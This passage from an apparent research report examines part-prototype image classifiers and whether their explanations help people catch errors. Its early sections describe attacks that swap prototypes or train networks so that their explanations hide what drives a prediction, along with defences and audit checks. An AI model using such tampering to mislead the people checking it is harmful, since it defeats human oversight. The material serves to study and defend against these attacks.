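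The experiment shows what a network can display after someone with full access has tampered with it. It does not establish Baniecki and Biecek's stronger conclusion that the attack reveals an inherent flaw and that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". In an untampered ProtoViT, projection takes each prototype from a training photograph of the species it represents, and the experiment gives no reason to think that those pictures mislead. Evidence that they do would have to come from tests on unaltered networks, such as tests of the similarity gap.

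Part of the result applies to unaltered networks. A car patch could replace a bird patch only because the network already represented the two similarly. But learning to tell bird species apart does not require a network to represent birds and cars differently. It matters more to an overseer whether the network confuses the heads of two sparrows, which is a separate question.

Baniecki and Biecek also suggest that confirmation bias could hide such a swap when the screen shows only small patches. This is plausible, since a dark car door can look like a dark wing. But their experiments measured accuracy, not whether people noticed the cars.

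The substitution does not work on PIP-Net, which has no projection step and no stored patch vectors to replace. This protects the model's computation, but anyone who chooses the collection that PIP-Net's example pictures come from can still change what the user sees without altering the model.

PIP-Net's ability to abstain was also less dependable than its developers' results suggested. Baniecki and Biecek trained it on skin lesions and bone X-rays, then gave it photographs of birds. It accepted about 65% of them as the kind of image it had been trained on, and it never abstained outright.

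A network can also be trained so that its explanation conceals what changed its prediction.

### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the training set so that the network learns to resist them. Hoffmann and colleagues tried a fast version of it on ProtoPNet. The share of photographs in which they could move a match fell from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18 and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. Accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. The explanations become harder to distort, but an overseer would face about 20 more wrong answers in every hundred, so this training makes sense only where deliberate attacks are a serious concern.

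Augmentation, which means varying the training images at random, needs far fewer resources. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training image with a probability of one half, regardless of species, so compression was no longer associated with the class. Accuracy on the original test photographs was 76% to 78%, between 1.9 percentage points lower and 0.6 points higher than that of ProtoPNets trained without compression. Compressing an image still changed the scores of the top prototypes, but much less than before. However, developers have to know which variation to add. A hospital that randomises compression, for example, may still have a different scanner for each group of patients.

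A more general approach is to limit how strongly the network reacts to any small change. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, start from a guarantee that holds when a classifier picks the class of the nearest prototype. If an image's vector lies at distance 2 from the nearest prototype of the right class and 5 from the nearest prototype of any other class, the answer cannot change unless the vector moves by more than 1.5, half the difference between the two distances.

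In a deep network, this guarantee does not extend to pixels, because a tiny change to the image can move the vector a long way. However, if the network never magnifies a change by more than a factor of L, the image can safely change by up to 1.5/L, which is 0.5 when L = 3. Reducing L does not automatically give more protection, because it also pulls the vectors closer together, which reduces the 1.5.

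Khan and colleagues encourage a low L by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network if the vector moves too far. This takes much less computation than adversarial training. On handwritten digits, their prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under an attack that could change each pixel by up to a fifth of its range, while networks without the limit failed almost completely. But the training checks only a sample of possible changes, so neither the limit on L nor the guarantee is certain.

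The experiments tested whole-image prototypes on small images and measured whether the answers held up, but not whether the explanations did. Limiting how far the vectors of a photograph's regions can move could in principle protect explanations too. If they can move only slightly, a match cannot move from the head to the belly unless both regions were already almost equally close to the prototype. This still needs to be tested on a part-prototype network.

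ProtoTTA, a method by Abootorabi and colleagues, adjusts the network while it is in use instead of changing how it is trained. It uses unlabeled incoming images to make prototype similarities more decisive. On damaged bird photographs, it raised ProtoViT's average accuracy from 51.9% to 60.1%, although the gain on JPEG compression was only 0.6 points.

This has drawbacks for oversight. The model in use is no longer exactly the one that an auditor examined, and a stored prototype may no longer equal the network's encoding of the image patch shown for it. The method also sharpens the matches for whichever species the network already ranks highest. It skips images whose matches look unreliable, but when a confident answer is wrong, it may make the evidence for that answer look stronger.

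None of these measures would reveal that someone had replaced the prototypes. To detect that, an auditor has to trace each prototype to a complete, correctly labelled photograph in the approved training set. The auditor can then run that photograph through the network again and confirm that it produces the stored vector. A program can do this for 2,000 prototypes, and it would catch the cars immediately. The check requires access to the network and its training images, which a supplier may refuse to give. It would also miss the compression shortcut, because those prototypes come from the right photographs.

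Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models instead where security matters. Such a model first predicts attributes that people have named and labelled, such as whether a bird has a dagger-shaped bill, and then predicts the species from those attributes. Nobody can replace "dagger-shaped bill" with a headlight the way they replaced ProtoViT's prototypes, because the model has no projection step and learns each concept from labelled examples. If the model learns a shortcut through one of its concepts, a person can at least see the concept's name and question it.

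These are good reasons to expect protection from substitution, but not from other attacks. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) showed that small changes to an image can remove a concept from the model's output or add a false one. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that this can happen without changing the predicted class. This is the same kind of failure as a head prototype on a belly, but the user reads a false word instead of seeing an odd picture. The word may be harder to catch because, unlike the picture, it doesn't show the user where to look.

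*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also found no uniform advantage when it compared a concept bottleneck model with a standard model on generated bird images. The concept model was more robust to attacks in latent space but less robust to attacks on the concepts themselves. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposed a defence against hidden tampering with the training of concept models, although Baniecki and Biecek later wrote that nobody had yet studied such tampering.

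Labelled concepts also require people to label the training images for every attribute. Some newer models avoid this by generating the concepts automatically, but an attacker could then target the generator instead.

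## Measuring whether part-prototype explanations help people catch errors

A prototype explanation can be faithful, recognisable and stable without helping people reject a wrong prediction. Testing whether it helps requires showing people wrong predictions and counting how many they reject. Few studies of part-prototype networks do this. In the largest, *HIVE*, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions, but the study lacks a comparison that would show whether the explanations caused this.

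### Designing the test

A test of error detection needs many wrong predictions. A model that is 85% accurate makes only about three errors in 20 cases, so researchers usually include more. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used a classifier with 86% accuracy but picked the cases so that half of its answers were wrong. Including more errors gives a more precise estimate of how often people catch them, but people may become more suspicious of a model that errs so often.

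Participants must not be able to tell whether a label is correct from the class name alone. If a classifier labels a photograph of a dog "snowmobile", anyone can reject the label without looking at the explanation. Researchers can hide the class names or use classes that participants don't know, such as species of sparrow.

A control group should see the same predictions without explanations. Suppose people reject 45% of wrong predictions when they see prototypes. That is an improvement if the control group rejects 30%, but a loss if it rejects 60%. Hiding the class names makes this comparison harder, because the control group then has no information about what was predicted. One solution is to show both groups the same reference photographs of the predicted class and add the prototypes for only one group.

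Researchers also have to report results for right and wrong predictions separately, because an overall score can rise even when people catch no more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance, which counts both accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

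### Comparing people's answers before and after the AI's

If someone gives the right answer after seeing the AI's right answer, they may have learned it from the AI or known it already. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask participants to answer alone first, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. From participants' first and final answers, they calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), the ratios introduced earlier.

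Suppose a person identifies 20 birds and then sees the AI's answers. In six cases the person was wrong and the AI was right. The person switches to the right answer in three of them, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 3/6, or 0.5. In five cases the person was right and the AI was wrong. The person keeps the right answer in four of them, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 4/5, or 0.8. The other nine cases, where both were right or both were wrong, don't count towards either ratio.

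Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The highlights raised RAIR from 0.30 to 0.39, which means they helped people correct their own mistakes. RSR was 0.72 without the highlights and 0.69 with them, which is not a significant difference, so there is no sign that they helped people resist the AI's mistakes.

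RSR ignores cases where the person and the AI both call a fake review genuine. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) note in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that the traditional measure, which uses only the final answer, counts such cases as over-reliance. RSR is also little use when participants can't do the task alone. Few laypeople can pick the right bird species out of 200, so almost no cases would count.

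Asking participants for a first answer may also change the result. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A test that includes this step may therefore overstate how well people will do in a workplace where they see the AI's answer from the start.

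### How *HIVE* tested four kinds of explanation

Kim and colleagues recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and ran 19 studies with 50 people each. They tested two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and two methods that show heatmaps, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that contributed to an ordinary classifier's answer. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions, and its heatmap shows how much each region contributed.

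All four methods classified the CUB birds, and the participants never saw the species names. In the agreement task, each person looked at ten photographs, each with one prediction and its explanation. The model had misclassified five of the ten. Participants rated their confidence in each prediction on a four-point scale, and Kim and colleagues counted the top two ratings as believing the prediction was correct.

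With ProtoPNet, people believed 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of wrong ones. Both figures depend on how well people can tell correct predictions from wrong ones and on how willing they are to believe predictions in general. Signal detection theory separates that ability from that willingness, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that accuracy and agreement rates do not show whether a system has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

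The ability to tell the two apart is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"). *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) gives the usual formula:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

When people oversee an AI, the hit rate is the share of its wrong predictions that they reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct predictions that they reject. Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. If people reject correct and wrong predictions equally often, d′ is 0. Someone who rejects 84% of wrong predictions and only 16% of correct ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

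ProtoPNet's hit rate was 46.4% and its false-alarm rate 26.8%, so d′ is −0.09 − (−0.62), or about 0.53. Kim and colleagues do not report d′, so the author calculated the values in the table from their results. The last two rows come from *Supplementary material for “HIVE”* and cover a version in which people also saw three example photographs of the predicted species.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ (author's calculation) |
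|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| BagNet with example photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM with example photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 0.62 |

People could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones to some extent with ProtoPNet, but hardly at all with ProtoTree. To check whether the format of the ProtoTree task was the problem, Kim and colleagues ran another version in which people picked the first step they disagreed with in the tree. Accuracy was 52.8%, which is not reliably better than guessing. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree for fruit, so they understood how such trees work.

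The two heatmap methods that also show example photographs have a higher d′ than ProtoPNet. This comparison is fairer than the one among the four methods, where ProtoPNet appears best, because ProtoPNet's screen also includes the photographs that its prototypes come from. These results don't support the idea that matching parts helps people more than a heatmap and a few pictures of the predicted species.

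The order of the methods is uncertain, however. Each study used ten sets of photographs and therefore at most 50 wrong predictions. By a rough calculation, ProtoPNet's 53.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The methods also explain different networks, which make different mistakes. BagNet is 74.2% accurate on CUB and the classifier behind Grad-CAM is 81.0% accurate, so BagNet's additional errors may be the more obvious ones.

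Kim and colleagues also simplified ProtoPNet's explanations by leaving out the heatmaps, similarity scores, weights and class totals. Someone who saw the full explanation might do better, for instance by noticing that all the scores were unusually low, or might just find it harder to read.

### What these rates would mean in use

Half of the predictions in the agreement task were wrong, but a model in service makes fewer errors. Suppose a model is 85% accurate and people check 1,000 of its answers, rejecting right and wrong ones at the rates measured for ProtoPNet. This is again the author's own calculation:

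| | People accept | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 622 | 228 | 850 |
| Model is wrong | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Total | 702 | 298 | 1,000 |

People catch 70 of the 150 errors but also reject 228 correct answers, so fewer than one in four of their rejections is justified. A specialist who re-examined these 298 rejected cases would find about 25 more errors than in a random sample of the same size, which would contain about 45. With ProtoTree's rates, people would reject 345 answers and catch 56 errors, while a random sample of 345 would contain 52.

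Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the rejected answers. If a specialist can answer them all correctly, the number of right answers rises from 850 to 920. If people replace them with their own guesses, there will probably be fewer right answers than if they had accepted everything, because most of the rejected answers were right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds the same in a general model of advice-taking, where accepting the AI's advice becomes more beneficial as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the person.

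A more accurate model makes the problem worse. At 95% accuracy and the same rates, people would catch 23 of 50 errors and reject 255 right answers. The rates might also change, since people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

### The missing comparison

Kim and colleagues compared results with chance rather than with a group that saw predictions without explanations. They explain that, with the species names hidden, such a group would have had no relevant information.

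People with no useful information could not tell right predictions from wrong ones, so their sensitivity (d′) would be about zero. The d′ of 0.53 for ProtoPNet therefore indicates that its pictures provide some useful information.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust wrong predictions, and describe this as confirmation bias. But people who saw predictions without explanations might also believe most of them, simply because they expect computers to be right. ProtoPNet's explanations would have reduced misplaced trust if people without them believed 70% of the wrong predictions, but increased it if they believed 40%. The results are consistent with confirmation bias, but they don't establish that the explanations caused the misplaced trust.

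Hiding the names also removes information that an overseer would normally have. Someone who reads "Florida jay" can look the species up or remember what one looks like. They might catch more errors than *HIVE*'s participants did, even without an explanation, and the study can't show whether prototypes would help them further. Kim and colleagues say that their set-up is far from real use and that an ideal test would involve subject experts, such as experienced birdwatchers.

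### Picking the right answer out of four

In the distinction task, which Kim and colleagues treat as their main test, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. Showing several explanations at once was meant to reduce confirmation bias. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Photographs the model classified correctly | Photographs the model misclassified |
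|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested |

Kim and colleagues tested the prototype networks only on photographs that the model had classified correctly, because prototype explanations take a long time to study. Each participant saw only four photographs in the ProtoPNet version, which still took twice as long as the heatmap versions. In the ProtoTree version, participants saw most of the path through the tree and made only the last two decisions.

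When the model classifies a photograph correctly, its first choice is the right answer, so people can succeed by picking the class with the most convincing explanation, even if they would do the same when the model is wrong. Grad-CAM's results suggest that this matters, because its participants did well on correctly classified photographs but no better than guessing on the others. ProtoPNet's 54.5% shows that its explanations often favour the model's first choice in a way people can see, but it provides no evidence that people would notice when that choice is wrong.

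### Why easier measures don't answer the question

Many studies ask people to predict a model's answer, but people can do this without realising that the answer is wrong. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants who saw Grad-CAM explanations for misclassified photographs identified the class the model had chosen 53.6% of the time, but the right class only 26.4% of the time. Davoodi and colleagues' participants guessed most networks' answers correctly, but they may have been no better at spotting errors.

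People's ratings of their own understanding are no more reliable. After the agreement task, ProtoTree's participants rated theirs at 3.7 on average, on a scale where 3 is "fair" and 4 is "good", although they could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones. When they learned how they had done, the average fell to 3.4. Across all the studies, it fell from 3.8 to 3.5. Several people wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody wrote that they had expected to do worse.

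People can prefer a model with explanations even when it is less accurate than one without. Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over the one with explanations they had just used. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for identifying birds, 8.2 for recognising groceries at a checkout and 10.9 for autonomous driving. One participant wanted more accuracy when the stakes were higher because, without explanations, "there's no way for me to question or check its progress".

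The ability to check a model is useful only if people can use it. After *HIVE*'s agreement task, participants who had seen ProtoPNet's explanations wanted a model without explanations to be 9.4 points more accurate before they would choose it for driving, which means 89.3% instead of ProtoPNet's 79.9%. In 1,000 cases, ProtoPNet would make 201 errors. At the measured rates, people would catch 93 of them and miss 108, and they would also reject 214 correct answers. The more accurate model would make 107 errors even if nobody checked it. This comparison is this report's own, and it applies *HIVE*'s bird results to a hypothetical choice.

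Buçinca and colleagues compared these measures. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether the fat content was above a given level. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of ingredients it had recognised. People who only predicted the AI's answer were right 64% of the time with either explanation. Other participants judged the meals themselves. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. Yet 63% of them preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. Testing only people's predictions would therefore have shown no difference between the designs, and choosing by preference would have favoured the one with which people missed more errors.

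Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can ignore it and accept the AI's advice when making a real decision. The way researchers observe people can also affect the results. When 11 other participants did the decision task while saying their thoughts aloud, eight preferred the similar meals. Talking may have made them think about the explanations more than they normally would.

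### What recent prototype papers measure

Human studies are rare in research on explainable AI. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) searched 18,254 papers and found only 128 that included one. Several recent papers on prototypes include human studies, but these are usually not about errors.

In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), people judged whether the patches of a prototype belonged together and whether splitting the prototype in two made it more consistent. *PiPS* (2026), which explains models that label the regions of an image, reports 26 usable responses to questions such as how good the explanations were. Neither study included questions about errors, and neither did the *DisParQ* study described earlier.

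Borycki and colleagues come closer to measuring whether explanations help people catch errors. In one part of their ProDG study, participants chose between explanations made from classes the model considered likely and explanations made from random classes. Participants picked the better match 73% of the time on ImageNet. But a random class is usually easy to rule out. An overseer more often has to choose between two similar classes that the model confuses.

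In the *ProtoSSL* study of electrocardiograms, participants judged whether each stored example was a good example of the predicted diagnosis and whether its match with the new recording was "convincing". The first judgement is useful for an audit, but the second could be misleading because a convincing match would count in the model's favour even when the diagnosis was wrong.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to testing error detection. One group of 25 people saw prototypes of a simulated car's driving decisions, and another 25 received no explanation. The paper reports that prototypes helped people anticipate the car's failures but did not make them more confident overall. Including a group without explanations is a clear advantage over *HIVE*. However, predicting when a system will fail is different from rejecting a particular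 wrong decision, and both groups were small.

### AI models in place of human participants

If AI models responded to explanations as people do, researchers could test error detection far more often. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) repeated five human studies with 14 AI models as participants. They compared only how people and models ranked the explanations, because earlier work had found that models often reproduce the direction of an effect but not its size. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes the same pattern in its review of earlier simulations.

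AI participants can rank explanations in the same order as people do even if they catch errors at different rates. Suppose people catch 50% of errors with one explanation and 40% with another. A model that catches 55% and 52% still ranks the first explanation higher, but one that catches 55% and 60% reverses the order. Kenny and colleagues show that the order is always preserved if the model's two deviations from the human results differ by less than the gap between those results. Small differences between explanations are therefore the hardest for AI participants to reproduce.

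One of the five studies, on reliance on AI, adapted an experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which people classified cases with no AI, with AI advice and highlighted features, or with AI advice and similar examples. Four of the 14 models ranked the three conditions exactly as people had, and all 14 rankings correlated positively with the human one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of all possible rankings of three items would correlate positively with the human one. All 14 models are unlikely to have done so by chance, but models trained on similar text may share the same tendencies.

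This study also doesn't show whether AI participants can stand in for people who check prototype explanations. It measured overall accuracy, not how many wrong answers the participants rejected. It had no condition in which participants received AI advice without an explanation, and the AI participants received the explanations as text instead of matched image patches.

Another problem is that an AI model may be able to answer correctly without advice. In a second version of the reliance study, which used short biographies, the models did so well alone that advice could do little to improve their answers. The same could happen with birds, because a model that recognises a Brewer's sparrow will reject "clay-coloured sparrow" whatever the prototypes look like, while a layperson has to depend on the pictures. This problem would be more likely with more capable models.

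Kenny and colleagues expect AI participants to complement tests with people, not replace them, and suggest using the AI participants to decide which explanations to try on people first. About 100 responses per model is a reasonable start, since this usually ranks the explanations in the same order as a larger sample from the same model. Collecting more responses makes a model's ranking more stable but no closer to the human one. An overseer can't use even a correct ranking to work out how many errors people will miss. Before using an AI participant, researchers can give it the predictions without any explanation. If it already rejects most of the wrong ones, they can't use it to test whether the prototypes would help a person reject them.

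## What people do when shown similar past cases

*HIVE* had no group that saw predictions without explanations, so it can't show whether prototypes make people miss more errors or fewer. Several experiments in which people saw whole similar cases do include such a group, or record what people decided before they saw any AI advice. These experiments are probably also a fairer test of explanation by example, because a whole photograph or biography is easier to take in than a dozen matched patches.

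Experiments on showing people similar past cases have had conflicting results. In one, people who saw two similar cases did better than they had alone and better than the AI. In another, people who saw similar cases gave up more of their own correct answers.

### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) gave each of 26 people one of two tasks. Half judged whether someone in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with an AI's answer while thinking aloud. For eight cases, the answer came with a feature-based explanation, which marks the details that influenced the AI most. For the other eight, the answer came with the two most similar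 cases from the training data, each shown with the AI's answer and the true answer.

| Task | Alone | AI with marked features | AI with similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI was right in 62.5% of these cases, so people who saw similar cases were more accurate than both the AI and their own earlier performance. The statistical support is moderate, since the gain over working alone is significant for professions (p = 0.04) but only borderline for incomes (p = 0.07). The marked features made no significant difference compared with working alone in either task. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so part of the gain may come from the answer itself. When the AI was wrong, people did about as well with similar cases as they had alone, but the marked features lowered their accuracy.

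Casolin and colleagues did include a group that saw only the AI's answer. Their 274 participants named the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each possible species. They then saw the AI's answer, which was right for seven of the 12, and could change their own. In the table, a higher RAIR means that people more often corrected a wrong answer when the AI was right, and a higher RSR means that they more often kept a right answer.

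| Shown with the AI's answer | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted pixels | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Two similar photographs | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Two similar photographs with highlights | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

The similar photographs did not improve people's accuracy, but they seem to have made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

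The statistics support only part of this pattern. Both ratios differ significantly across the four groups, but the clearest comparisons combine the two groups that saw similar photographs. Together, these groups had a lower RSR than people who saw only the answer, by 1.0 to 24.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and a higher RAIR than people who saw only highlighted pixels, by 0.3 to 32.9 points (99% confidence interval). The experiment does not establish that similar photographs without highlights lowered RSR, or that similar photographs raised RAIR compared with showing only the answer.

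The individual scores are also imprecise, because each person saw only five wrong AI answers and Casolin and colleagues assigned a score of 50% to anyone with no relevant cases.

A second task in the same experiment suggests that people understood the examples. Participants had to guess the AI's answer from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both examples showed the species it had named, people who saw examples guessed its answer about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighted pixels. People could tell from the examples which species the AI had named, but in the first task this did not help them see that it was wrong. This part used only four photographs, so the size of the difference may depend heavily on which ones were chosen.

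Casolin and colleagues cite two other studies, whose results also differ. Humer and colleagues found that similar examples helped people identify wrong advice in an image task but made no difference when the advice was right. Wang and Yin found that marked features helped people accept right predictions and reject wrong ones, while examples did not.

People and AI were almost equally accurate in both main experiments. People working alone were right about 60% of the time, and the AIs were right 62.5% and 58% of the time. One common explanation for such conflicts, that blindly trusting the AI helps when it is much more accurate than the person, therefore can't explain the difference between the two experiments.

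A recent experiment that did not use examples also suggests that the AI's accuracy is not enough to predict an explanation's effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) held the AI's accuracy at 60% in two tasks. In visual puzzles, people solved 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with AI advice, and adding explanations to the AI's answer made no significant difference. In logic questions, adding an explanation written by a language model raised people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference on the logic questions is large.

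### Whether the true answers are on the screen

A more promising explanation is that participants in the two studies saw different information about the similar cases. Chen and colleagues showed the AI's answer and the true answer for each case. Casolin and colleagues left both out because they wanted to compare the examples with highlighted pixels, which don't contain that information.

With the answers on the screen, people could see when the AI had also been wrong about the similar cases, and many took this as a reason to distrust its new answer. To check how much this mattered, the table combines detailed results from both tasks in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. It covers the 78 decisions in which the AI was wrong and people saw similar cases.

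| What the similar cases showed | Decisions | Right when alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong about both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| AI right about at least one | 55 | 23 | 14 |

When the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, people corrected some of their own mistakes and rarely made a new one by following the AI. In the other decisions, the share of right answers fell from 42% alone to 25% with the AI. Results were about as bad with marked features, where people were right in 31 of 78 such decisions alone and in 16 with the AI. So without a clear warning, similar cases led people to adopt the AI's errors here too, which largely resolves the conflict with the bird experiment.

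The counts are small, and the same few cases recur across participants. The cases with a warning also seem to have been easier, since people were right about them more often when they decided alone. But the warning was accurate, because in the 130 decisions where the AI was right, it had never been wrong about both similar cases.

Wang and Yin's result fits this account. As Chen and colleagues point out, Wang and Yin chose only examples that the model had classified correctly, so their participants could not have received such a warning.

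If most of the benefit comes from the warning, people may not need to compare the cases. A program can check whether the model misclassified the nearest stored cases and, if so, flag the new case for review. This requires stored cases that the model gets wrong. A network that classifies nearly all of its training images correctly would almost never trigger the warning, so a developer would need to draw the stored cases from data that the network did not train on.

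The usual part-prototype display can't provide this warning. In ProtoPNet, projection gives every prototype the label of its own species, so the labels shown beside an answer match it even when the answer is wrong.

### Pictures that all support the same answer

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested whether marking the matching regions, as a part-prototype network does, helps people. Their 355 participants judged whether an AI had identified a bird correctly, and half of its answers were wrong. All participants, including the group that received no explanation, saw six reference photographs of the named species and the AI's confidence.

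The simplest explanation came from a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses the 20 most similar training photographs, of which participants saw up to five. Two other classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, re-rank the 50 most similar photographs by how well five pairs of small regions match. For these two, participants saw five photographs with coloured boxes around the matching regions.

The table adds d′ (sensitivity), calculated from the two rates beside it. Two of the rates in the table were calculated from the overall accuracies that Nguyen and colleagues report.

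| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 1.05 |
| Similar photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 1.35 |
| Matched regions (EMD-Corr) | 84.9% | 50.3% | 1.04 |
| Matched regions (CHM-Corr) | 86.0% | 53.5% | 1.17 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that matched regions help people reject the AI's errors, and the rejection rates support this conclusion. But people who saw matched regions also rejected more of the AI's correct answers. Their d′ was about the same as without an explanation, or slightly higher, so most of the change was a greater willingness to reject answers. Similar photographs without boxes had the opposite effect. People accepted nearly everything and missed two-thirds of the errors, even though their d′ was the highest in the table.

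Each row involves a different classifier, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot, so small differences in d′ mean little. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which some participants saw the same photographs from the same classifier with the boxes hidden. Showing the boxes raised overall accuracy from 65.7% to 69.7% for CHM-Corr and from 64.1% to 67.6% for EMD-Corr, so the boxes themselves changed people's judgments. However, in a test where half the classifier's answers are wrong, people who accept too many of them can become more accurate just by being more suspicious.

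The balance changes when the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose it is right in 850 of 1,000 cases and people respond at the rates in the table. With no explanation, they would catch 62 of the 150 errors and reject 86 right answers. With CHM-Corr's matched regions, they would catch 80 errors and reject 119 right answers. With plain similar photographs, they would catch 50 errors and reject 32 right answers. Matched regions would be the better choice where missing an error is far worse than rechecking a right answer, but telling people to be more suspicious might have much the same effect.

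The plain photographs may have been so persuasive partly because the screen showed only pictures of the species the classifier named. If the nearest-neighbour classifier named a species that made up only half of the 20 most similar photographs, participants would see a confidence of 50% and five pictures of that species, but none of the ten photographs of other species. In one trial, both the nearest-neighbour classifier and CHM-Corr mistook a phoebe for an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the plain photographs accepted the answer, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's matched regions rejected it.

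Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why matched regions make people more sceptical. The photographs chosen by region are more varied, so some may look less like the new bird. Some boxes also mark background or other uninformative areas, and these visible flaws in the explanation may weaken people's confidence in the AI.

Including pictures from rival classes might help, as several of Chen and colleagues' participants suggested, but perhaps only if those pictures resemble the new case. Wang and Yin always showed one example that the model assigned to the same class as the new case and one that it assigned to a different class, and these examples did not improve people's decisions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the examples were not consistently similar to the new case. In the bird task, a picture of a Brewer's sparrow could help someone question the answer "clay-coloured sparrow",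 whereas a picture of a gull would only make that answer look better.

### When an error is cheap to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

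They tested this with mazes, the kind of task that Fok and Weld use to illustrate verification. Participants had to choose the correct exit out of four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the exit the AI chose. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the path reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no detectable difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25, where people could more easily find the exit themselves. Two further changes to the explanation support the account:

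- Written directions such as "left, up, right" led to more over-reliance than the highlighted path, and to about as much as the AI's answer alone.
- When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Professional overseers, who have more at stake than online workers, might therefore check more carefully than most participants in these studies.

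The account explains some of the results on birds. Participants in Casolin and colleagues' study already had reference photographs of the species, so two more did little to make checking easier. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the boxes improved accuracy on birds but made no significant difference on everyday categories, which are easier for most people. This matches the finding that the path helped only in the hardest mazes.

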